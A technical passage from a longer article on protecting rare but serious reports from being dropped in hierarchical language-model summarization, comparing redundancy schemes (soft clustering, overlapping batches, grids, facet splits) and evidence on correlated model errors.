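To protect R, each call has to pass on a serious event even if only one report mentions it. A majority rule works well for relays when 20 sensors observe the same intruder, but here it would drop R every time, by 19 votes to one.

Such a rule also passes on mistakes. If a leaf call wrongly finds a liver failure in one harmless report in 1,000, a collection of 400 harmless reports has about a 33% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance below 5% would require an error rate of less than one in 7,800. Tay and colleagues give a similar example, in which the fusion centre raises the alarm whenever any relay does. If the number of relays grows fast enough, a false alarm becomes almost certain. The office can tolerate more false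 alarms than an automatic system can if the summary names the report behind each alarm, because staff then need to open only that report to check it.

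## How can one source be sent through several branches?

In a plain tree R has a single route, meaning one path by which its content can travel from a batch to the root summary. The office can add routes by putting R in more than one batch. The redundancy factor, r, is the number of different batches that receive each source. If every report goes into r batches, then

number of reports × r = batch size × number of batches

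With 400 reports, batches of 20 and each report placed in two batches (r = 2), the office needs 40 leaf calls instead of 20. Methods of adding routes differ mainly in which reports get extra routes and which other reports are in R's second batch.

### Soft clustering

Soft clustering can place one report in several clusters, whereas K-means puts each report in exactly one. It estimates the probability that a report belongs to each cluster and assigns the report to every cluster whose probability exceeds a threshold. Sarthi and colleagues chose soft clustering for RAPTOR because a passage often bears on several topics and so belongs in several summaries.

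The version they used, a Gaussian mixture model, treats each cluster as a cloud of points that thins out away from its centre. The probability that report x belongs to cluster k is

γₖ = πₖNₖ(x) ÷ (the sum of πⱼNⱼ(x) over all clusters j)

where πₖ is the cluster's share of all the reports and Nₖ(x) is the density of its cloud at x. If the clouds are round and equally wide, Nₖ(x) is proportional to e^(−d²/2s²), where d is the distance from x to the centre and s is the width of the cloud.

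In the made-up embedding used earlier, R lies 0.8 from a normal liver test and 1.41 from a kidney failure. Suppose those two points are the centres of two equally large clusters, and s is 0.6. Then

- normal liver tests: e^(−0.64/0.72) = 0.411
- kidney failures: e^(−2/0.72) = 0.062

Dividing each by their sum gives R a probability of 0.87 for the liver cluster and 0.13 for the kidney cluster. *Recursive Abstractive Processing for Retrieval in Dynamic Datasets* (Chucri, Azouz and Ott, 2024) describes a system that adds new documents to an existing tree and can assign a document to every cluster for which its probability is above 0.1. Under that rule R joins both clusters. In the liver cluster it contradicts its neighbours, and in the kidney cluster it is one organ failure among several. The kidney cluster's summary might mention R's liver or just say that some patients had organ failure.

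R could easily lose this second route. If there are 100 liver reports and 20 kidney reports, the difference in πₖ cuts the kidney probability from 0.13 to 0.03. The threshold matters as much. Luo and colleagues set it to 0.5 in DTCRS. A report's probabilities add up to 1, so at most one cluster can exceed 0.5, and a threshold applied this way never gives a report a second route.

Soft clustering does even less for most topic outliers. If two clusters of equal size have centres one unit apart on a line, and s is still 0.6, a report halfway between the centres has a probability of 0.5 for each cluster and gets two routes. A report two units beyond one centre has a probability of 0.999 for that cluster, although it fits neither. The formula only compares the clusters with one another, so a high probability doesn't mean a good fit. The extra routes go to reports that lie between clusters, such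 as one about a patient with both headaches and nausea. A claim outlier benefits if it shares something besides its topic with another cluster, as R does here.

### Overlapping windows and new shuffles

If the reports stay in order of arrival, the office can overlap the batches. *A Sliding-Window Approach to Automatic Creation of Meeting Minutes* (2021) used windows of length 1,024 that advanced by 128, so most parts of a transcript appeared in eight windows each. A language model summarized each window, and the system put a remark in the minutes if the remark supported at least one summary.

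The office could use overlapping batches, with reports 1 to 20 in the first, 11 to 30 in the second, 21 to 40 in the third, and so on. Every report except the first ten and last ten would then be in two batches. A report in the middle of one batch would be near the edge of another. Report 20, for example, would be tenth in the second batch but last in the first. This helps either kind of outlier if the model neglects the middle of its input. Overlap also keeps together some linked reports that a boundary would otherwise separate. Chucri and colleagues overlap their text chunks by 50 tokens, and their preliminary experiments suggested that larger, overlapping chunks improved the output.

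However, 9 of R's 19 neighbours are also in the second batch, and the rest of that batch arrived at about the same time as R. If R arrived during a week of normal liver tests, it will probably be grouped with normal liver tests in both batches.

Reshuffling changes a report's neighbours more thoroughly. The office shuffles all 400 reports and builds a tree, then shuffles them again and builds another. On average, fewer than one of R's 19 neighbours in the first tree (19 × 19/399, or 0.9) shares its batch in the second. This gives both kinds of outlier another chance. A claim outlier may share a batch with fewer reports that contradict it, and a topic outlier may land in a batch where fewer complaints have two or more supporters. But the odds are the same in every shuffle, so a model that always ranks points by support will often omit R from both trees.

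In *BatchPrompt*, Lin, Diesendruck and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea on tasks with definite answers. They put many questions in one prompt, repeated the prompt with the questions in a different order each time, and took the majority answer to each question. On 320 yes-or-no questions in batches of 64, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 72.8% with one round to 86.3% with nine, compared with 90.6% when each prompt held one question. Since the batches kept the same members, the gain came from changing the order rather than from grouping the questions differently.

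Majority voting is the wrong way to combine summaries for protecting R. If the office builds three trees and only one root summary mentions the liver failure, a majority vote would remove it. In Lin and colleagues' test, every round produced an answer to every question, so two answers of "no" counted against a "yes", whereas a summary that omits R contains no judgement about it. The rule for the meeting minutes suits R better because one supporting summary is enough to keep it, but that rule also keeps any mistake that appears in a single tree.

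### Laying the reports out as a grid

In group testing, medical laboratories have long had ways to put one sample into several pools. *Group Testing* (2019), a survey of the mathematics, starts from a noiseless model in which a pool tests positive if at least one of its samples is positive. The equation for r above also applies to designs that put every sample in the same number of pools and make all the pools the same size.

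The simplest such design is a grid. *Sample pooling methods for efficient pathogen screening* describes arranging 96 samples in a 10 × 10 grid and making one pool from each row and one from each column, for 20 pools in all. If only one sample is positive, its row and column pools test positive, and the sample is where they cross. If two samples in different rows and columns are positive, the positive rows and columns cross at four places, and the laboratory can't tell from the pools which of those samples are positive.

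The same layout works for reports. Here are 16 of them, with one topic in each row:

| Row | Column A | Column B | Column C | Column D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headaches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Liver tests | 5 | 6 | R | 8 |
| Nausea | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Poor sleep | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |

Each row and each column is a batch of four, so there are eight batches and each report is in two. R's row also contains reports 5, 6 and 8, all with normal liver tests, so the summary of that batch might be "liver tests were generally normal". R's column also contains reports 3, 11 and 15, on headaches, nausea and sleep. Nothing in that batch contradicts R, and no complaint has more support than any other, so "one patient had confirmed liver failure" has a good chance of being included. A fact that is hard to notice in one of its batches may therefore still be included in the summary of the other.

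For the full collection, the office would use a 20 × 20 grid with 40 batches, one for each row and column. The 100 liver reports fill five rows, so each column contains five of them. The claim-outlier R is therefore one of 20 liver reports in its row but one of only five in its column. No two reports share more than one batch, which independent shuffles can't guarantee. The topic-outlier R gains less because its row is already a loose mixture, as is its column. In either case, later merges can still drop both mentions of R, and the office has twice as many leaf summaries to merge.

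A laboratory needs the crossing because a positive pool doesn't reveal which sample caused the result. A leaf summary can include a provenance tag, an identifier that stays attached to a statement and names its source. One mention of R with its report number is then enough to locate it, so the number of crossings matters much less for text. However, a negative result is less informative for text. In the noiseless model, a negative pool shows that every sample in it is negative, whereas a leaf summary that doesn't mention liver failure doesn't rule it out in any of its 20 reports.

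In *A Two-Dimensional Pooling Strategy for Rare Variant Detection on Next-Generation Sequencing Platforms*, researchers pooled DNA from 576 samples in grids and accepted a rare variant only if it appeared in both a row pool and a column pool. This rule was sensible because most of the single-pool signals they checked were false. An office that borrowed the rule along with the layout, and so required two mentions, would lose R whenever either leaf call omitted it. The office can check a single mention more directly by opening the report.

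### What pooling does to a weak signal

Laboratories have measured literal dilution in pooled tests for the virus that causes COVID-19. The standard test copies genetic material in cycles, roughly doubling the amount each time. A pool of eight samples with one positive starts with an eighth of that sample's concentration, so it should need three more cycles to detect. In *Lessons from applied large-scale pooling*, Barak, Ben-Ami and colleagues (2021) compared pools with individual samples in 902 cases and found a difference of 2.9 cycles.

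Larger pools can cause a test to miss a weak sample. In *Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency*, pools of eight detected 97.9% of positive samples, while pools of 32 detected 81.6%. Among weakly positive samples, the rate fell from 92.3% to 30%. These percentages are imprecise because the experiment used only about 40 pools of each size, but the drop for weak samples is large.

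Batch size can matter more than the number of routes. *Combinatorial group testing for efficient scaling across biological applications* (Talamanca and Trouillon, 2026) compares two designs for finding one active compound among 96 samples. At a low concentration, a grid with 20 small pools found the compound, but a design with seven pools, each containing up to half of the samples, missed it. Both designs worked at ten times that concentration. Similarly, if the office added routes by making its batches much larger, R could have more routes but a worse chance on each.

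Text has no rule like "three cycles for a pool of eight", because a vivid report can survive in a batch of 100 while a vague one can disappear in a batch of five. Group-testing theory can represent part of this with a probability u that a positive item goes unnoticed in any one test. *Boolean Compressed Sensing and Noisy Group Testing* (2009) proves that a number of tests proportional to 1/(1 − u)² is enough to find the positive items reliably in large collections. If u rises from 0 to 0.5, that number quadruples. But the theorem assumes the same u for every positive item, while R's chance of being overlooked depends on its wording and the other reports in its batch.

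Barak and colleagues also found a benefit of grouping that the office could imitate. Some weak positives, which they called hitchhikers, shared a pool with a strong positive. The strong sample made the pool test positive, so the laboratory retested everyone in it and found the weak ones. This happened more often than random mixing would predict because families and roommates often ended up in the same pool. The office could similarly reread all 20 reports in a batch whenever the leaf summary mentions a serious event. If R triggered the rereading, it might reveal another patient whose report mentions only tiredness and dark urine. A plain tree doesn't include this step, and a batch with no strong report wouldn't trigger it.

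### Random assignment to crowd workers

Group testing is difficult because samples are mixed, while research on crowd workers deals with unreliable readers. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2011) models a business that pays anonymous people to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture is suitable for children. Each worker answers one batch of questions, and several workers answer each question. Worker j is right with probability pⱼ, which the business doesn't know.

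They fix the number of workers per question and the number of questions per worker, then assign the questions at random. The office could do the same by writing each report's number on two cards, shuffling the 800 cards and dealing 20 to each of 40 batches. By their formula, this puts about (2 − 1) × (20 − 1)/2 = 9.5 reports into the same batch twice, which wastes the second copy. Redealing those cards would fix the problem, and the grid avoids it.

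Random assignment gives each worker many different partners, so an algorithm can estimate who is reliable. It gives more weight to workers whose answers tend to agree with the current best answers, updates the answers, and repeats. Karger and colleagues measure the quality of the crowd by

q = the average of (2pⱼ − 1)²

In the average q, a worker who guesses counts as 0 and a perfect worker counts as 1, so q is 0.5 if half the crowd guesses and the other half is always right. With enough questions, and a crowd good enough for the algorithm to work, the probability of a wrong final answer is at most about e^(−Crq), where r is the number of workers per question and C is a constant. Each extra worker per question lowers this limit by the same factor. There is also a proof that, for the worst kind of crowd with a given q, no method of assignment can reduce the cost of reaching a given error rate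 by more than a constant factor.

That exponential improvement does not carry over to R. The model assumes that all questions are equally difficult and that workers make errors independently once their reliability is fixed. If R describes the liver failure in dry laboratory terms, every leaf call may be more likely to miss it. The workers also differ from one another, whereas 40 calls to one language model resemble 40 batches given to the same worker, so comparing the calls reveals little about which to trust. Each worker must also answer every question in the batch, while a leaf summary can omit a report.

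Karger and colleagues also asked whether it helps to look at early answers before assigning more questions. They found no significant gain, since the number of answers needed grows at the same rate either way. This result depends on workers coming and going, so that the business can't send more work to the good ones. The office would instead use early results to find reports that need another reading, and a model in which all questions are equally hard can't show the value of that.

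### Extra routes for selected reports

The office could copy only the reports that look unusual or serious, instead of all 400. Software would score every report with a measure such as the outlier factor used for the opinions on tariffs. The 20 highest-scoring reports would stay in their ordinary batches and also go into one extra batch, which would start a branch for anomalies. Common complaints couldn't crowd R out in that batch, as in a batch of HDBSCAN's leftovers. Morrissey's *ReadingMachine* also gives separate batches to claims that fit no cluster, but in its first round of summaries each of those claims appears in only one batch.

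This branch suits topic outliers. If the embedding mostly reflects topic, the claim-outlier R lies close to the 99 other liver reports and gets an ordinary score. To catch it, a model could first reduce each liver report to a single field, "normal" or "abnormal", and software could send any report with the rare value to the extra batch. Someone would have to decide which fields to extract, and the step would miss R if the model recorded its result incorrectly.

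The office could also select reports by severity, using a code on the form or a search for words such as "failure" and "hospital". Severity works for both kinds of outlier because it doesn't depend on what the other reports contain. It also avoids sending the complaint about the colour of the box by a second route. But it misses R if R's code is wrong and its text doesn't contain the expected words.

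A model's own confidence ratings can also show which questions need more rounds. In a second version of *BatchPrompt*, the model marked each answer as "confident" or "not confident". A question left the batch once the model had given the same confident answer twice in a row. About 80% of the questions finished within two rounds, which left a smaller batch for the rest. With 32 questions per batch, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was 90.9%, about the same as with one question per prompt.

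The office may benefit as much from smaller batches as from the extra reading. If it reread 20 flagged reports in four batches of five, each report's even share of a 300-token summary would rise from 15 tokens to 60. But an ordinary summary contains no confidence rating for the reports it leaves out, so the office would need a separate model call to label every report, with labels such as "possibly serious", "not serious" or "unsure". Even then, R would get no extra route if the model misread it and confidently labeled it "not serious".

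### Splitting a report by facet

A report can also use several branches without anyone copying it. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on 50 debates from the European Parliament, held in 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches. Their two-level method works as follows:

1. A model summarizes each speech under fixed headings, including its issues, positions, arguments and proposals.
2. It writes one summary of all the issues in the debate, one of all the positions, one of all the arguments and one of all the proposals.
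3. It merges these four texts into the final summary.

They compared this with three alternatives. The first summarized the whole debate in a single pass, and the second did the same with an instruction to give all speakers equal attention. The third, a one-level method, merged the speech summaries directly, without the step for each facet. Five models used all four methods on both the English translation and the original multilingual transcript of each debate, which produced 2,000 summaries.

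To score a summary, another model, Qwen3, extracted everything the summary attributed to a given speaker. Software then rated how closely the extract matched the original speech in meaning, from 0 to 1. A speaker the summary ignored scored 0. Three people checked a sample of 30 extracts and judged 96% of them accurate.

Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores. With x as the speaker's place in the debate, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end,

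log(score ÷ (1 − score)) = a + bx + cx²

and each method can shift a, b and c. The two-level method changed b and c enough to reduce the effect of speaking order in all five models, and these changes were statistically significant. The instruction to give equal attention had no significant effect on b or c in any model. It did lower a for GPT-5 by 0.73, which means worse scores for the earliest speakers.

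The two-level method also lowered a, by 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.24 for GPT-5 and 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Putting the published coefficients into the formula shows which scores rose or fell. Each cell gives the fitted score for a single pass, then for the two-level method.

| Model | Start of debate | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 → 0.38 | 0.17 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.28 |
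| GPT-5 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.40 → 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 → 0.26 | 0.18 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 → 0.10 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 0.11 → 0.09 |

Speakers in the middle gained in every model. Part of that gain came from the earliest speakers in the three stronger models and from the last speakers in the two small ones. This distributes attention more fairly but doesn't protect everyone better, and a report that already came first in its batch could do worse.

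The extra level mattered. With the one-level method, the order effect improved significantly only in GPT-5. It got worse in Phi-4 and Gemma 3, and Phi-4's fitted scores were 0.08 in the middle and 0.55 at the end. Giving each source its own leaf summary is therefore not enough if a weak model then makes little use of the summaries in the middle of the list.

The two-level method also did not remove differences related to who was speaking. Speakers of less widely used languages still scored lower, and the Claude models still covered left-of-centre parties more fully. The method corrected an effect of position, whereas R may be omitted because of its content.

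The method splits each speech between summaries instead of copying the whole speech into each one, so a proposal normally still has only one route, through the summary of proposals. There it is condensed together with the proposals from every other speech. The debates averaged about 25 speeches, close to the office's batch size, but 400 reports would produce 400 entries under each heading, and those entries would need further batches.

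Suppose the office used symptoms, test results, treatment and outcome as its facets. R might then contribute yellow skin under "symptoms", abnormal liver tests under "test results", withdrawal of the medicine under "treatment" and liver failure under "outcome". These different facts point to the same event, so R would have some real redundancy. The claim-outlier R would benefit most under "outcome", where the 99 patients with normal liver tests may have nothing serious to report. If R's only unusual content were one laboratory value, that value would appear only under "test results", among 99 normal ones.

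## How much protection does each extra route add?

Suppose that each route loses R's liver failure before the root with probability m = 0.4. If the routes succeed or fail independently, the probability that all r of them lose it is

mʳ

Three routes then cut the risk from 40% to 6.4%. The second route removes 24 percentage points, the third 9.6 and the fourth 3.8. Each route adds less protection than the one before, but enough of them would bring the risk close to zero.

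The routes are probably not independent, since dry wording in R could make every leaf call overlook it.

### Routes that fail together

A simple formula allows for this. Let c be the share of cases in which all routes have one common outcome, and let the routes be independent in the remaining cases. Then

probability that all miss = c × m + (1 − c) × mʳ

With c = 0.5 and three routes, this is 0.2 + 0.032 = 0.232. The first term doesn't contain r, so no number of routes can bring the risk below 0.2.

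The share c is also the correlation between misses on any two routes. Both routes miss with probability cm + (1 − c)m². Subtracting m², the probability if the routes were independent, gives the covariance, cm(1 − m). Dividing that by the variance for a single route, m(1 − m), gives c. In the example, both routes miss 28% of the time instead of 16%, so the covariance is 0.12. The variance is 0.24, which makes the correlation 0.5.

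All routes also end at the same root, which can drop R even after it arrives. If the root does so with probability q, then

total loss = q + (1 − q) × probability that all miss

The table uses m = 0.4 and q = 0.1.

| Routes | Independent, before root | Independent, total | c = 0.5, before root | c = 0.5, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.460 | 0.400 | 0.460 |
| 2 | 0.160 | 0.244 | 0.280 | 0.352 |
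| 3 | 0.064 | 0.158 | 0.232 | 0.309 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.205 | 0.285 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.280 |

With three correlated routes, halving q to 0.05 would lower the total loss from 0.309 to 0.270. Adding more routes instead, no matter how many, can't lower it below 0.280.

The formula assumes that extra copies don't change the root's choice. A root that tends to keep repeated points may be more likely to keep R if three leaf summaries mention it. But if every report has three routes, the root must also condense three times as many leaf summaries, which could make it more likely to drop R. In a taller tree, two copies of R may be merged below the root, and every step from there on can lose both at once, so copies protect R best if they stay separate until they are at or near the root.

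### What the correlation leaves out

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that the correlation between pairs of models does not determine how often three or more models all fail. For three routes with m = 0.4 and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the probability that all three miss can be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.28.

The answer depends on why the routes fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offer an explanation that suits reports well. They studied programs that several teams write separately for the same task, and assumed that some inputs are harder than others. For the office, let θ be the probability that a route misses a particular report, and suppose that routes are independent once θ is fixed. Then, across all reports,

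probability that all miss = the average of θʳ

correlation = the variance of θ ÷ m(1 − m)

Routes are independent across the collection only if every report is equally easy to miss. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, not the 25% expected if they were independent.

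The common-outcome formula is a special case. With c = 0.5 and m = 0.4, it describes a collection in which routes always miss 20% of the reports, never miss 30%, and miss each of the rest with probability 0.4. Chen uses a different version, in which all models fail together with probability π and otherwise each fails independently with probability a, giving π + (1 − π)aʳ. Setting π to 0.25 and a to 0.2 produces the same m and the same correlation. A third possibility is that θ varies smoothly from 0 to 1, for instance according to a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 0.6. The three versions agree exactly for two routes and then separate:

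| Why routes fail together | 2 routes | 3 routes | 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common outcome | 0.280 | 0.232 | 0.200 |
| Shared failures only | 0.280 | 0.256 | 0.250 |
| Smoothly varying difficulty | 0.280 | 0.224 | 0.112 |

An office that tested two routes could therefore predict the effect of a third fairly well, but not the effect of ten.

Chen's data suggest that some questions defeat nearly every model. The test compared the actual failures with a model similar to the one in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026). For each question, every language model j gets a hidden score

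Zⱼ = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξⱼ

where U is a random number shared by all the models, ξⱼ is a random number for model j alone, and ρ is the correlation between hidden scores. A language model fails when its score is below a threshold. As the number of language models grows, the predicted chance that all of them fail approaches zero. Among 67 language models on 330 mathematics questions, this approach predicted that all would fail on 2.1% of the questions. In fact they all failed on 5.2%, or 17 questions, with a 95% interval of 3.0 to 8.1%.

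The form of the question also mattered. Chen tested 52 models on a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, and at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 questions in the same collection, every model failed the same 10. Summarization resembles the second test because the prompt doesn't list R's diagnosis as one of four possible answers.

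### Programs written 27 times

Engineers had met this problem in safety-critical software, where several teams write the same program and the system follows the majority. Eckhardt and Lee considered programs that each fail on average twice in 10,000 inputs. They calculated that bringing the system's failure rate below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but 17 if the inputs varied in difficulty by a plausible amount.

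They also found a limit that extra programs can't overcome, because on some inputs more than half of all programmers would make a mistake. The office can do better if one mention of R is enough. A majority vote would usually miss a report that each route misses 60% of the time, but ten independent readings would all miss it only 0.6% of the time. The only reports that extra routes couldn't help catch would then be those that every route is certain to miss.

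*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether different versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs that decide whether to launch an interceptor at a radar target. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

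The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, compared with about 126 cases expected from their individual failure rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults tended to be subtle. For example, several programmers checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Knight and Leveson warn that the result applies to one small program and doesn't show that redundancy is useless.

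In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They varied the agent, the model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the first 200 tests. In the main run of a million cases, at least two programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected. The most common fault was drawing a circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same cases in 55% of pairs by different agents and 65% of pairs by the same agent.

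A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times. Extra versions can therefore remove about two thirds of failures even when the failures are far from independent.

### Do language models overlook the same content?

Many studies of correlated errors count how often models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did this for 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and for 71 models on 14,042. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time in the first set and 60% in the second. The rates expected from random guessing were 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models.

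Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that uses the probability each model gives to every answer option:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. More accurate models may lower m, but they could also raise c.

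These agreement figures are not values of c. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A route can omit R in only one way, so it doesn't matter whether routes would have given the same wrong answer. The office needs to know how often they fail on the same report.

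Another test by Kim and colleagues is closer to R's situation because it involves selection. In their simulated job market, each firm chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose applicants independently, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview, but about 20% got none when language models ranked them. The common-outcome formula then gives a c of about 0.26. Some firms used the same model, which raises c, and models may have had good reason to agree that an applicant was unsuitable.

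For summaries, the best evidence comes from repeated runs. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* had each model summarize the same document five times at each length and checked which claims each summary included. Agreement between runs was about 0.80 for clinical trial abstracts and about 0.75 for other texts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For two routes with equal miss rates, this measure equals c. Chen found a similar correlation of 0.80 between errors in one model's repeated answers.

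Two things could make c lower for R. First, each run in the summary test received the same input, while the office's routes put R among different neighbours. Second, the test covered all kinds of claims, from a trial's main subject to minor details. Models will consistently include the main subject and omit minor details, which raises the overall figure, but they may be less consistent on borderline content.

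*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates random variation from shared bias in small models' estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. Repeated answers were almost uncorrelated around a model's average error on a question (−0.01 to 0.03). But different models' average errors were correlated across questions, at 0.64 to 0.67 by measures that limit the effect of extreme values. On two sets of questions, combining 15 models reduced the bias by a factor of only 1.00 to 1.04, compared with 3.87 for independent errors.

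Rerunning a call therefore helps preserve R if the model sometimes picks it out, but not if the model always treats R's wording as routine.

### What makes routes less alike?

The evidence is strongest for using a different model on each route. Chen compared repeated answers by one model with answers by six models of similar accuracy, and found a correlation of 0.80 for the single model and 0.42 across the six. If those figures applied to R, with m still 0.4, three routes through one model would all miss it 33% of the time, and three routes through different models would all miss it 21% of the time. On a set of mathematics questions, however, the correlation between models was 0.59.

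A second model can help even if it is weaker. For two routes with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and correlation c,

probability that both miss = m₁m₂ + c × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose one model misses R 30% of the time. If it runs twice and the misses have a correlation of 0.80, both runs miss R 25.8% of the time. If the second run instead uses a different model that misses R 50% of the time, and the correlation is 0.42, both runs miss R 24.6% of the time.

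Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared several kinds of variation on 224 programming problems. They calculated the gain from taking a majority vote of three programs, as a share of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The share was 27% when all three programs came from one model and 44% when they came from at least two models. Mixing programming languages raised it from 37% to 44%. Mixing prompts that asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach raised it only from 41% to 44%.

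The score for shared failures was also higher on edge cases (3.39) than on ordinary tests (2.04), which would suggest that extra routes protect unusual reports less. But this score rises with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge cases as ordinary tests, so that alone may explain much of the difference.

Choosing a varied set of models is difficult. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected 200 groups of models for their diversity and compared them with equally capable groups. By one measure, the difference in how often the diverse groups shared wrong answers was −0.014 (interval −0.029 to +0.002), so the true effect could be zero. In the summary test, models from the same family did not consistently agree more than models from different families. The fact that two models come from different companies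 is therefore weak evidence that they will notice different content.

The prompts in Nogueira and colleagues' test changed how the model approached the problem but not what it had to produce. A summary prompt can also change what the model has to produce. If the prompt on one route is for the main themes and the prompt on another is for the most serious event in any report, R has to meet a different standard on the second route. That should lower m on the second route as well as the correlation, but we can't tell by how much from the coding results.

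Indirect evidence supports changing the order of the texts. Lin and colleagues got better results from GPT-4 by asking it the same batch of questions in different orders, which would have been impossible if it had made the same mistakes each time. However, those questions had definite answers, and R's position may matter less than its wording.

Different neighbours are a plausible remedy for the claim-outlier R in particular. Suppose the model misses R 70% of the time in its grid row, because the row is full of normal liver tests, and 10% of the time in its mixed column. If the two calls are otherwise independent, both miss R 7% of the time. Two independent routes that each miss R at the average rate of 40% would both miss it 16% of the time, so different batches can do better than independent copies. Eckhardt and Lee note the same possibility for two programs that fail on separate inputs.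 But if R is missed because of its dry wording, the column may miss it 70% of the time too, and the advantage disappears.

None of the studies of correlated errors described here had a model summarize the same report alongside different neighbours. The planted-report experiment could do this by putting each planted report in three batches. Counting how often all three leaf summaries omit the report would be more useful than measuring pairwise correlations.

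### Rejoining copies at every level

So far, the copies of R have travelled separately until the root. A network can also let each summary draw on several summaries from the level below, so that a copy lost on one path can be replaced from another. Broadcasting theory studies this kind of repair. One node sends copies of a bit, 0 or 1, through a network in which each link flips the bit with probability δ, and researchers study whether the nodes many levels away still reveal the original bit.

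In a chain they soon don't. Each link multiplies a node's advantage over guessing by 1 − 2δ. With δ = 0.1, the node after ten links is right only 55% of the time. In a tree where every node sends copies to b others, the copies multiply as they become less reliable. A standard result is that information survives at any depth if

b × (1 − 2δ)² > 1

With δ = 0.2, two copies per node are too few and three are enough. But each node in such a tree has only one parent, so it can't correct a mistake by comparing messages.

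In *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2018), Makur, Polyanskiy and Mossel study networks in which a node has several parents and no path leads back to its start. They analyse nodes that follow the majority of their parents and nodes that use AND and OR rules. Their *Broadcasting on Bounded Degree DAGs* (2018) also covers regular two-dimensional grids.

Taking a majority can repair errors if the links are not too noisy. Suppose that three parents are each right with probability ½ + x, where x is small, and that their errors are independent. If each link independently flips its message with probability δ, the majority of the three messages is right with probability about ½ + 1.5(1 − 2δ)x. The advantage therefore grows from one level to the next if δ is below 1/6 and shrinks if δ is above it.

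For R, the main error is omission, and an OR rule fits better: a node passes on the liver failure if any parent's message contains it. Suppose that each link loses the finding with probability 0.4. Three separate routes of five links each deliver it at least once 22% of the time. If every node instead draws on three parents, and the losses are independent, the proportion s of nodes that have the finding changes from level to level as

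new s = 1 − (1 − 0.6s)³

After five levels, s is still about 0.90. The OR rule would also pass on any false report of liver failure, which is why the theory covers both missed and false reports.

The medicine tree can gain little from this because it has only two levels of calls. In broadcasting theory, an observer can also examine the whole last level, whereas the office's readers see only the root, and no later step can restore what it omits. The theory also assumes that noise is independent on each link. If every call to the same model overlooks R's wording, drawing on three parents will not recover it.

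Each node in the theory also carries only one bit, so adding parents takes up no extra space. A 300-token summary, however, has to leave more out when it draws on three times as many texts. In the last example, three parents can preserve R's finding in a deep network only if each link loses it less than two thirds of the time. Crowding that raised the loss rate from 0.4 to 0.7 would cancel the benefit.

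## Can redundancy give a source too much weight, or spread a mistake?

Suppose the office sends every report through three batches, and all three leaf summaries mention R's liver failure. The model that writes the root summary then receives three statements about a confirmed liver failure. If it takes them to describe three different patients, it will report three cases instead of one. This is double counting, or treating several copies of one source as independent sources.

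Counts of common complaints can be inflated in the same way. If 80 of the 400 reports mention headaches, the counts in the leaf summaries could add up to 240, and a model given the total of 400 reports might estimate the rate at 60% instead of 20%. Copying only some of the reports also changes the proportions. If the 20 most serious reports get a second route, they fill 40 of 420 places, or 9.5%, although they make up 5% of the collection.

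The error can be worse when someone draws a conclusion from the cases. Suppose the office puts the odds that the medicine damages the liver at 1 to 100, and a confirmed case is ten times as likely if the medicine causes damage than if it doesn't. One case raises the odds to 1 to 10, a probability of 9%. Three independent cases would raise them to 10 to 1, or 91%, but three copies of R still justify only 9%.

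Extra routes also can't correct an error in the report itself. If R's author misdiagnosed the patient, three leaf calls could all repeat the diagnosis accurately, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

### How sensor networks handle shared information

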